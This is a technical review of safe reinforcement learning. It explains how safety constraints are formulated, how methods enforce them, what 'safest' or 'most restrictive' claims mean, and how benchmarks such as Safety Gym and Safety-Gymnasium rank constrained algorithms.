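# Testing claims that safe reinforcement learning methods respect their safety constraints

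## What is a safety constraint in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures progress on the task. Over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go at a superhuman level, control robots and choose content for social media users. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent avoid harmful events, such as collisions, and researchers usually write that requirement as a constraint.

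Papers on safe reinforcement learning regularly present a new method as the safest so far, or as the best at respecting constraints. The evidence needed to support such a claim depends on which constraint the claim is about. Researchers use several kinds of constraint, and an agent can satisfy one while violating another.

### The constrained Markov decision process

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated test tasks for safe reinforcement learning research. In a simple example, a small robot with one motor for turning and one for driving moves across a flat floor towards a goal. When it arrives, the simulator puts a new goal somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark hazard zones, which the robot can physically drive through.

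The robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns its sensor readings into an action. An episode is one run from a starting position to a time limit. The robot receives reward for approaching and reaching goals. A separate number, the cost, is 1 at every step the robot spends in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, and the episode cost is the sum over the whole run. The simulator rearranges the floor before every episode, so the same policy may have an episode cost of zero in one episode and a high one in the next. A policy therefore has a distribution of episode costs, and a constraint has to specify which feature of that distribution it limits.

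The standard model, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), limits the average. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ for the cost and $\pi$ for the policy. The designer picks a cost limit $d$ and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over all episodes the policy could produce. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit.

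Definitions of a safety constraint differ in whether they discount later costs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a hazard step at time 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, so a limit on discounted cost is not a limit on the number of unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues sum costs without discounting in their experiments, as do the examples below.

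Ray and colleagues give two reasons against replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each hazard step. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty will produce a required level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty sets no limit on what happens during training, even when the final policy is safe. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, below which further reductions in cost no longer make the system usefully safer, and a cost limit expresses this directly.

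Critics reply that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so a constraint only moves the problem. Ray and colleagues answer that agents can also learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule against striking people should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular product. The objection still matters for interpreting results. In the easier constrained version of the Goal task, the cost function does not penalize hitting a fragile vase on the floor, so a robot could knock it over in every episode and still record zero cost.

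### One policy under five constraints

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing the constraint. An example policy shows how much the main forms differ. It has a cost of 0 in 90 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10, and the limit is 25. The example assumes that these proportions are the policy's true long-run behaviour, so there is no sampling error.

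| Form of constraint | Requirement | The 90/10 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average episode costs at most 25 | Average 10: satisfied |
| Chance constraint | At most a chosen share of episodes cost more than 25 | Share 10 percent: satisfied if the designer tolerates 10 percent, broken at 5 |
| Tail cost (CVaR) | The worst 10 percent of episodes average at most 25 | Average 100: broken |
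| Limit at every state | In each state, the expected cost of the next action stays below a threshold | Broken wherever the policy reliably drives into a hazard |
| Almost-sure limit | Every episode costs at most 25, with probability 1 | Broken in one episode out of ten |

The expected-cost constraint would still allow this policy even if each of its ten bad episodes had a cost of 250, because the average would be exactly 25.

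A chance constraint has the form $\mathbb{P}(C > d) \le \varepsilon$, where $C$ is the episode cost and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of episodes that the designer will allow to exceed the limit $d$. It suits tasks with a clear failure, such as a collision, but it does not account for how bad a violation is. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) expresses the constraint through the value-at-risk, the smallest cost that a share $\alpha$ of episodes does not exceed. For the 90/10 policy, the value-at-risk at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 0 because nine episodes in ten have zero cost, and it would still be 0 if every other episode had a cost of a million.

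The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), or tail cost, averages over those worst episodes. Chow and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The number $\nu$ is a threshold, and the second term adds the average excess above it, divided by the tail probability $1 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0$, the average excess is 10 and the scaling factor is also 10, so the result is 100. A threshold of 50 gives 50 + 10 × 5, which is also 100, and no other value of $\nu$ gives a smaller result.

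Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that any policy that meets a tail-cost limit also meets the chance constraint with the same limit and the same tail. The 90/10 policy shows that the reverse is not true. Tangri and Calliess also explain that narrow tails are hard to estimate. When the designer cares about the worst 1 percent, a batch of 100 episodes contains about one relevant case, so estimates vary widely. They train against a bound that uses only the mean and variance of the cost, but this bound is conservative. For the 90/10 policy, with mean 10 and standard deviation 30, the bound on the probability of exceeding 25 is 80 percent, while the true probability is 10 percent.

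Different limits on single states or steps are easy to confuse. Ray and colleagues mention one that averages cost only over the actions the policy might take in a given state, so a state that occurs once in a thousand episodes counts as much as a common one. Wachi and colleagues also list a limit on the expected cost at each time step, averaged over episodes. If the agent spends the first 100 steps of each of the ten bad episodes in a hazard, the expected cost at each of those steps is only 0.1, so the policy would satisfy a threshold of 0.1 per step.

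An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability 1, not just on average over episodes. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) motivates it with the example of an aircraft, for which landing safely with probability 0.99 may not be enough. The method tells the agent how much of its safety budget remains, which in the robot example starts at 25 and drops by one with each unsafe step, and applies a heavy penalty once the budget falls below zero. Training with a finite penalty does not prove that the policy satisfies the constraint, and in a Safety Gym task a few of the method's episodes still went over budget.

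Even an almost-sure constraint with this limit permits 25 unsafe steps in every episode. A policy that takes 24 unsafe steps in every episode therefore satisfies it, and also passes the expected-cost, chance and tail-cost tests. That policy enters a hazard zone in every episode, while the 90/10 policy does so in only one out of ten. Which policy is safer depends on whether the harm comes from any contact with a hazard or from long exposure to it.

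A limit on expected cost restricts the probability of ever entering a hazard only when the limit is very small. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that this probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected-cost limit of 0.05 therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step at or below 5 percent. A limit of 25 gives no information about this probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

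### Soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees

Methods also differ in how firmly they enforce a constraint. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, the method encourages the agent to satisfy the constraint, for example by penalising violations. At the middle level, the system satisfies the constraint with at least a stated probability. At the highest, it satisfies the constraint at every step. The paper places the expected-cost constraint of the standard CMDP at the lowest level.

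Their middle level applies to individual time steps, so even a high probability of safety at each step can allow violations in most episodes. If violations at different steps were independent, a robot that was safe at each step with probability 0.99 would complete about 37 percent of 100-step episodes without a violation.

The levels also differ in what they require of the designer. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods with soft constraints need no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings, because the agent learns about safety from experience, including unsafe experience. Probabilistic methods rely on a statistical model and sometimes miss an unsafe action. Hard guarantees require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behavior of the real system. With such a model, a safety filter, which blocks or changes any action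 it cannot confirm as safe, can keep the agent within bounds from the first training step. These methods cannot be used without such a model, and their guarantees depend on its accuracy. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as with voltage limits in a power system, and soft constraints for training in simulation or for limits that express a preference.

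The word "guarantee" can refer to different forms of constraint. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove under stated assumptions that, with high probability, every policy their method runs keeps its expected cost within the limit. This guarantee applies during training and is much stronger than merely encouraging low cost, but the 90/10 policy would still satisfy it because it limits only expected cost.

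### How agents learn to respect a limit

The simplest approach is a fixed penalty, where the designer chooses a weight $\lambda$ and the agent maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks. Results were highly sensitive to the weight, and the best value varied from task to task.

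Lagrangian methods adjust the weight, now called the Lagrange multiplier, during training. After each round the algorithm estimates the average episode cost $J_C$ of the current policy and sets

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5, $\eta$ 0.01 and $d$ 25. If the policy averages a cost of 40, the weight rises by 0.01 × 15 to 0.65, and hazards become more expensive for the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation.

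The weight also falls when the average cost is below the limit. If the algorithm had measured the 90/10 policy, with its average cost of 10, it would have lowered the weight from 0.5 to 0.35 and so reduced the penalty for hazards, even though ten episodes had a cost of 100. The update depends only on the average, and it pushes that average towards the limit from either side as long as extra risk brings extra reward. Spoor and colleagues' results on a version of the Goal task are consistent with this. Over ten training runs, agents with a limit of 25 ended at an average cost of 25.5, and agents with a limit of 10 ended at 9.1. The stricter limit reduced the average return from 22.8 to 6.6.

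The multiplier lags behind the policy because it reacts to violations that have already happened. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show the cost and the multiplier oscillating out of step, so that the agent repeatedly breaks the limit on its way to a solution. They dampen the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current size of the violation and to how fast the cost is rising. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, large settings for the multiplier's starting value and step size can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones can lead it to violate the constraint.

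Constrained policy updates build the limit into each learning step. The best-known example is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues. It uses episodes from the current policy to predict the reward and cost of nearby policies, then moves to the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It considers only small changes because the predictions get worse as the new policy moves away from the old one. The theory bounds how far a single update can overshoot the limit, so the claim is that expected cost stays within the limit, or close to it, throughout training.

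### Safety during training and safety of the final policy

A robot that learns in a factory has to be safe from its first day, whereas one that trains in a simulator has to be safe only once it is deployed, because simulated accidents harm no one. Vignola and colleagues write the stricter requirement as $J_C(\pi_n)\le d$ for every episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy used in that episode, and observe that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once training has converged. A method that meets this requirement has to start with some knowledge of the system, because otherwise no first policy can count as safe. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough prior model and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the system that the model allows.

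Wachi and colleagues record whether each method in their survey has a theoretical safety guarantee, and whether it applies during training, after convergence, or both. Of the 18 methods they list that learn by interacting with their environment under an expected-cost constraint, one has a guarantee for both phases, five have one only after convergence, and twelve, including the popular Lagrangian methods, have none. Of the ten methods for a limit that must hold almost surely at every step, nine have guarantees for both phases. Methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data cannot do damage during training, because they don't act in the environment then.

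To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means an average cost of 25 per episode. They acknowledge that the measure hides instability. For example, a run that averages 50 per episode in the first half of training and 0 in the second has the same cost rate as a run that stays at 25 throughout. But the first run broke the limit for half of its training and finished with a policy that never enters a hazard.

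## What does it mean to call a method the safest or the most restrictive?

A policy is safe if it meets some constraint. Calling a method the safest also compares it with other methods, so the claim depends on the constraint, the tasks, the measure and the other methods chosen. Four papers from 2021 to 2026 show how much these comparisons differ.

### Four claims and their evidence

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method, Provably Lifetime Safe reinforcement learning (PLS), is the "only method that satisfies the safety constraint in every task". PLS first trains a policy on recorded episodes, without acting in the environment. The policy takes a target reward and a target cost as extra inputs and is trained to produce episodes that match them. The match is imperfect, so a target cost of 20 can lead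 to an actual cost well above or below that. PLS therefore runs the policy in the environment and searches for better targets, trying only those that a statistical model predicts, with high confidence, will stay within the cost limit.

The constraint is on expected cost, with limits of 20 and 40 per episode. The comparison covers nine simulated tasks in which robots run or circle, six rival methods that also learn from recorded data, and five training runs per method. The claim is therefore that PLS's average cost was within the limit in all nine tasks, and single episodes could still have exceeded it. At the limit of 40, the closest rival, the constrained decision transformer (CDT), exceeded the limit in only one task, by 10 percent. CDT is the same kind of policy as the one inside PLS, but without the search for better targets.

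PLS also comes with a proof that, with at least a chosen probability, every policy it runs during the search has an expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that the designer knows one safe pair of targets to start from, that the statistical model is accurate, and that a known constant bounds how fast the cost changes as the targets change. In the experiments, the authors set this constant to 0, which would be correct only if the targets had no effect on cost. They acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur in practice.

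Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, claim the best compliance for their method, IP3O, on the Bullet Safety Gym tasks, with an exception for one task, CarReach. Many penalty methods act only once the agent breaks the limit. IP3O also pays the agent a bonus for staying below it. If $x$ is the estimated amount by which cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is $x$ when $x$ is positive and

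$$\alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$$

when $x$ is negative. The second expression is a negative penalty, and it levels off at $-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy one unit below the limit earns a bonus of 0.63 and a policy three units below earns 0.95, so the incentive to reduce cost further fades.

The evidence consists of training curves comparing IP3O with eight constrained rivals at a limit of 25, and the paper doesn't report the number of training runs. The result also depends on $\alpha$, which is 1.0 for Bullet Safety Gym, 0.5 for a set of speed-limit tasks and 0.1 for Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In two of the speed-limit tasks, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. For Safety Gymnasium, the paper states in one place that IP3O consistently adheres to the constraints better than its rivals, and in another that its violations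 are marginally above the best method's. The claim of best compliance therefore applies to IP3O with a particular $\alpha$ on particular tasks.

An older claim uses a much stricter constraint. In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) set the limit to zero and report that policies trained with their method, SSAC, reach zero violations after convergence. They argue that an agent that receives a cost only after touching a hazard has to keep touching hazards to learn where they are. SSAC replaces this cost with a safety index that rises as the robot gets closer to an obstacle or approaches it faster. The constraint requires the index to fall whenever it is well above zero and to stay below zero otherwise.

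Ma and colleagues tested SSAC on four Safety Gym tasks with five training runs each. SSAC's converged policies had no violations, while the standard constrained methods still had a few. SSAC had some violations early in training, so the claim covers only the final policies. In a separate simulation of a car turning left at a junction, a cost rate of about 0.5 percent remained. Ma and colleagues attribute it to a flaw in the traffic simulator that sometimes made other vehicles drive into the car after it had stopped. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents caused by others. The driving result may count as zero violations under that definition, but not under a rule against all collisions.

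Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared their method, CSPO, with 11 others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each and a cost limit of 25. CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the policy is over the limit. They claim that CSPO earns higher returns than other methods that meet the constraint and recovers faster from violations. They also write that it consistently achieves the best returns on the running tasks, but their results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, contradict this. FOCOPS earned a return of 2,871 there with a cost of 20.3, which is within the limit, while CSPO earned 2,008.

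### Which policies does "zero violation" cover?

SSAC's claim was about converged policies, but other papers use similar words about other phases of training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has "zero constraint violation" in its full title, but its algorithm begins with an estimation phase in which any policy it runs may be unsafe. After that phase, with high probability, every policy is safe, so the total violation stays below a fixed amount however long training continues. That amount may be more than zero.

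As with the cost rate, a method can reach zero violation on average over its policies even when many of them break the limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes zero average violation from the safety of every policy used during training.

Guarantees that cover all of training usually depend on the initial policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the violation throughout training if the initial policy is safe. If it is not, the violation shrinks to the same level over time, which is the only guarantee for a user who starts from a random policy.

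### Measures that rank methods differently

The PLS experiments show how the choice of measure can change which method ranks first. The table gives the published results, averaged over the nine tasks, for PLS, CDT and CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Costs are shown as fractions of the limit, and rewards are scaled so that the worst recorded episode scores 0 and the best scores 1.

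| Method | Cost limit | Tasks within the limit | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | 20 | 9 of 9 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| CPQ | 20 | 8 of 9 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| CDT | 20 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| PLS | 40 | 9 of 9 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| CPQ | 40 | 7 of 9 | 0.70 | -0.01 |
| CDT | 40 | 8 of 9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

At the limit of 20, PLS is the safest by the number of tasks within the limit, and CPQ is the safest by mean cost. Despite this low mean, CPQ's cost on the Hopper task was about three times the limit. Much of its low cost comes from policies that achieve very little, with a reward of 0.01 or less in five of the nine tasks. At the limit of 40, PLS is the safest by both measures.

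Methods can rank differently when safety is measured during training. On CSPO's Humanoid task, where a simulated human figure has to run without exceeding a speed limit, CSPO had the highest return among methods within the limit. But a rival method, CUP, had 36 violations during training compared with CSPO's 101, and another, APPO, recovered slightly faster from its violations. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its claim of fewer and smaller violations on this kind of measure, taken over all of training on two tasks.

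Comparing policies on their worst episodes instead of their average can also reverse a ranking. Of the example policies in the previous section, the 90/10 policy is safer on average, but the policy with 24 unsafe steps in every episode is safer in the worst episodes.

Methods also differ in the strength of their proofs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent behind a perfect safety filter never reaches a failure state, whichever learning algorithm trains it. This conclusion is stronger than PLS's high-probability bound on expected cost, but it depends on a stronger assumption, that the designer already has a perfect filter. A ranking by proofs therefore has to compare assumptions as well as conclusions, and it may not match a ranking by measured cost.

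### Does cost below the limit count as extra safety?

In a CMDP, reducing a policy's cost further below the limit does not make the policy better. Policies with expected costs of 5 and 24 both satisfy a limit of 25, and the better policy is the one with more reward. Belouadah and colleagues follow this rule when they highlight the best return among methods within the limit. On Humanoid, CSPO had a return of 6,497 at a cost of 18.0, and a rival called EPO had a return of 5,746 at a cost of 13.1, so CSPO ranks higher despite its higher cost. This is the right way to compare them if the designer has set the limit at the point where further reductions stop being useful.

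The margin is still worth examining because researchers estimate cost from a limited number of runs, and a sharp cutoff can turn a small measurement error into a failure. On the same task, a standard Lagrangian method had an estimated cost of 25.49, with an uncertainty of about 0.7, and so counted as breaking the limit of 25. Its true expected cost could easily be below that limit.

A margin also helps when the environment is uncertain. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, where a small disturbance could make the robot fall in. A path farther from the water takes longer but leaves room for error.

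A designer who wants a margin can choose a lower limit in the CMDP, but only if they know how large the margin should be. Benchmark studies often use a conventional limit that no one derived from an actual harm, so it makes sense for them to report cost below the limit as a separate result, next to reward. Ranking by lowest cost alone would favour policies like CPQ's, which often stay safe by not performing the task. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in IP3O, which keeps reducing cost after it has met the limit. This "restrictiveness" lowers the reward it can reach.

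### What makes a filter more restrictive?

For safety filters, restrictiveness has a more precise meaning. Let $A_F(s)$ be the set of actions that filter $F$ permits in state $s$. Filter $F$ is more restrictive than filter $G$ if $A_F(s) \subseteq A_G(s)$ in every state and, in at least one state, $G$ permits an action that $F$ blocks. Some filters can't be compared this way. For example, if one filter caps a robot's speed everywhere and another allows any speed but keeps the robot out of a corridor, each blocks actions that the other permits.

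The definition also applies to constraints, with sets of policies in place of sets of actions. An expected-cost limit of 10 is at least as restrictive as a limit of 25, because every policy that meets the first also meets the second. A Lagrangian method with a limit of 10 does not block individual actions, so calling it restrictive means something different from calling a filter restrictive.

Krasowski and colleagues describe three nested sets of actions:

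$$A_{\varphi}(s)\subseteq A_{s}(s)\subseteq A .$$

The largest set, $A$, contains every action the agent could take. $A_s(s)$ contains the actions that are safe in state $s$, and $A_{\varphi}(s)$ contains those the filter can prove safe. A sound filter never accepts an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one.

Suppose a robot is 3 metres from a wall. It chooses a speed between 0 and 5 metres per second, drives at that speed for one second and then stops at once. Any speed below 3 is safe. If its distance sensor reads 3 metres but may be wrong by half a metre, the filter can prove safety only for speeds below 2.5, so it also blocks the safe speeds from 2.5 up to 3. Blocking these safe speeds is called conservatism, and a more accurate sensor would reduce it without permitting any unsafe action.

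Oh and colleagues define the least restrictive filter using the largest control-invariant set, which contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is outside this set even though it has not yet crashed. The filter changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the set. Oh and colleagues prove that, if every episode starts inside the set, the best policy trained behind this filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. A more restrictive filter might block actions that the best safe policy needs.

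"Maximally permissive" expresses a similar idea for shields, which are filters that use a model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that gives each state a set of allowed actions and changes only actions outside that set. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compares shields by the policies they leave unchanged. A maximally permissive shield never interferes with a policy that already meets the safety requirement. If the requirement is that failure never happens, a shield can be both safe and maximally permissive.

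Heck and colleagues prove that when a safety requirement allows some probability of failure, a shield cannot in general enforce it without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door to certain failure. The agent must fail with probability at most 0.5. A policy that takes the bad door only in the left room meets this requirement, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. But if the shield allows both bad doors, a policy that takes both will always fail. The shield must therefore block at least one of them, which interferes with a policy that met the requirement.

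Heck and colleagues therefore propose "saturated" shields, which cannot permit any further policy without losing their safety guarantee. In the example, one saturated shield allows the bad door on the left and another allows the bad door on the right. Neither is more restrictive than the other, so there is no single least restrictive safe shield.

### A restrictive filter can be unsafe

Restricting an agent more does not always make it safer. A filter that only lets the agent switch off all its motors is as restrictive as a filter can be, since it leaves a single action. This filter prevents every collision for a ground robot parked in an empty room, but it makes a flying drone crash. Even a ground vehicle may need to move to stay safe, for example when a car is about to hit it.

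Even if a method is the most restrictive, someone must still show that the actions it permits are safe. A perfect filter permits as many actions as possible while preventing every failure covered by its assumptions.

### What a claim must specify

To make a claim of this kind testable, its authors need to state:

- the constraint, including what the cost function counts, the limit and any accidents that it excludes;
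- the phase, which may be every policy during training, an average over training or only the final policy, and whether the first policy must already be safe;
- the tasks, the rival methods and the settings of each method, including any that change between tasks;
- the measure that decides the ranking, how it treats cost below the limit, and the reward that each method earned;
- the number of training runs and test episodes, and the uncertainty in the result;
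- for a proof, its assumptions and the probability with which its conclusion holds;
- for a claim about restrictiveness, the filters or constraints under comparison, and whether the permitted sets contain actions or policies.

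## What do the standard benchmarks measure, and which methods do they favour?

A benchmark fixes many of these details in advance. It provides a set of simulated tasks, each with a reward and a cost function, and often a rule for ranking methods, so that researchers can compare a new method with others under the same conditions. Most of the main benchmark studies since 2019 have used a cost limit of 25 per episode and tested many of the same methods, but they disagree about which method is best.

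### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym through OpenAI in 2019 because papers on safe reinforcement learning used different tasks and procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. The benchmark has three robots. Point is the two-motor robot from the earlier example, Car steers with two independent wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can move to a series of goals, press the highlighted button among several, or push a box to a series of goals.

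The dangers are hazard zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and "gremlins", which are moving objects that the robot must not touch. Each combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no dangers and lets researchers check that an agent can learn the task. Level 1 has some dangers and Level 2 has many, and together they provide 18 tasks for testing constrained methods. Because the layout changes with every episode, an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. However, Ray and colleagues did not set aside any layouts for testing, so their results cover new arrangements of familiar objects, drawn in the same way as those in training.

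The standard benchmarks measure an agent's average return, its average episode cost and its cost rate over training. They rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet it, one ranks above another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure.

To average results over different tasks, Ray and colleagues compare each method with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm that ignores cost. They divide the method's return and cost rate by PPO's. For episode cost, they compare only the amounts above the limit:

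$$\text{normalised violation}=\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}}-d}.$$

Here $J_C$ is the method's average episode cost and $J_C^{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's. If PPO averages 125 on a task with a limit of 25, a method that averages 75 has a normalised violation of 0.5, because it exceeds the limit by 50 and PPO exceeds it by 100. Any cost below the limit counts as zero violation, so a very safe result on one task cannot offset a violation on another.

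The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs on each.

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is another standard algorithm, and the two Lagrangian methods add an adjustable penalty to PPO and TRPO. CPO's theory bounds how far each update can overshoot the limit. CPO kept most of PPO's return but also more than half of its excess cost. The ranking rule therefore places it below both Lagrangian methods, although their returns were only a quarter to a third of PPO's.

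Ray and colleagues called CPO's poor performance surprising because it contradicted the comparison Achiam and colleagues published when they introduced the method. They blamed approximation errors in CPO's updates and inferred that the Safety Gym tasks are harder than those in earlier tests. But their version of CPO also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original experiments had used. They tuned all the methods by hand and cautioned that the results may not show any method at its best.

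The Lagrangian methods' low violations came partly from agents that achieved very little. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.0 and a violation of 0.021. CPO had a return of 0.552, but its violation of 1.065 was higher than that of PPO, which ignores cost. An agent that makes no progress on its task can therefore rank first if the other agents break the limit. The Point robot gives better evidence for the Lagrangian approach, because TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of PPO's return there with a violation of 0.014.

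### More robots, tasks and implementations

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym because software it relied on was no longer supported. It added new robots, tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, tasks for several agents at once, and speed-limit tasks, in which a simulated animal or human figure earns reward for running and incurs a cost for running too fast. An accompanying library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms.

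CPO's compliance depended heavily on the kind of task. In the published results, CPO exceeded the limit on 12 of 20 navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on 6. On the six speed-limit tasks, CPO stayed within the limit on all six and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on one. The navigation tasks have more randomness, which Ji and colleagues link to larger swings in performance. A paper that tested CPO only on speed-limit tasks could therefore report full compliance, despite CPO's frequent violations on navigation tasks.

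Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained methods kept their average cost within the limit on the speed-limit tasks. This is true of the average over the six tasks, but TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on the humanoid task was 2.38 times the limit.

That figure also depends on the implementation. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with older implementations of the same algorithms, including OpenAI's Safety Gym code. With OpenAI's code, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on the humanoid task was 0.01 times the limit, but the agent earned only 5 percent of PPO's reward. With a third implementation, the cost was 0.79 times the limit and the agent earned 71 percent of PPO's reward, about the same as with SafePO.

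FOCOPS, which computes an ideal constrained update and then fits the policy network to it, varied even more between implementations. On a task where a car has to press buttons, its cost was 1.21 times the limit in SafePO and 6.02 times the limit in the original code. CPO was more consistent, as all three implementations exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in the comparison. A mistake in one program is therefore less likely to explain CPO's poor results in Safety Gym.

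*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a larger library from the same research group. It adds methods that learn from recorded data and methods that plan with a learned model of the environment. The paper gives the average and spread of results for many of the library's algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. On a task where a car drives to goals, a method called CUP had an average cost of 36, plus or minus 90. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread this wide means that a few very high costs pulled up the average.

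*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added drones and jointed arms to the range of robots, and tasks such as chasing moving targets or keeping them out of a protected area. It also added "ghosts", which are hazards that move towards the robot. The benchmark has 72 preset tests. Unlike the other studies, this one set the target cost to zero, and the Lagrangian and CPO-type methods had difficulty reaching that target.

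Zhao and colleagues built every constrained method on top of TRPO, so that differences in the results would come from how each one handles safety. They also included safety layers, which correct each action before the robot takes it. One such layer fits a linear model of how an action affects the next cost, and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that the model predicts to be safe. This layer worked well on the drone and on an arm with three joints, but failed on a four-legged robot called Ant, because a linear model poorly approximates how Ant's movements affect cost.

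The Lagrangian methods were the safest group on average across four tests with simple and complex robots, and the safety layers were the least safe. On the robot arms, however, the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task, while the safety layers did well on both reward and cost. A ranking from wheeled robots may therefore not apply to arms.

### CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor. In the paper's speed tests, its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, which made a much larger comparison practical. Three of its eight tasks are navigation tasks like those in the older benchmarks. In the other five, a robot has to run below a speed limit, crouch under a low ceiling, step around hazard zones, walk without putting certain feet on the ground, or reach for a target with an arm while avoiding hazards.

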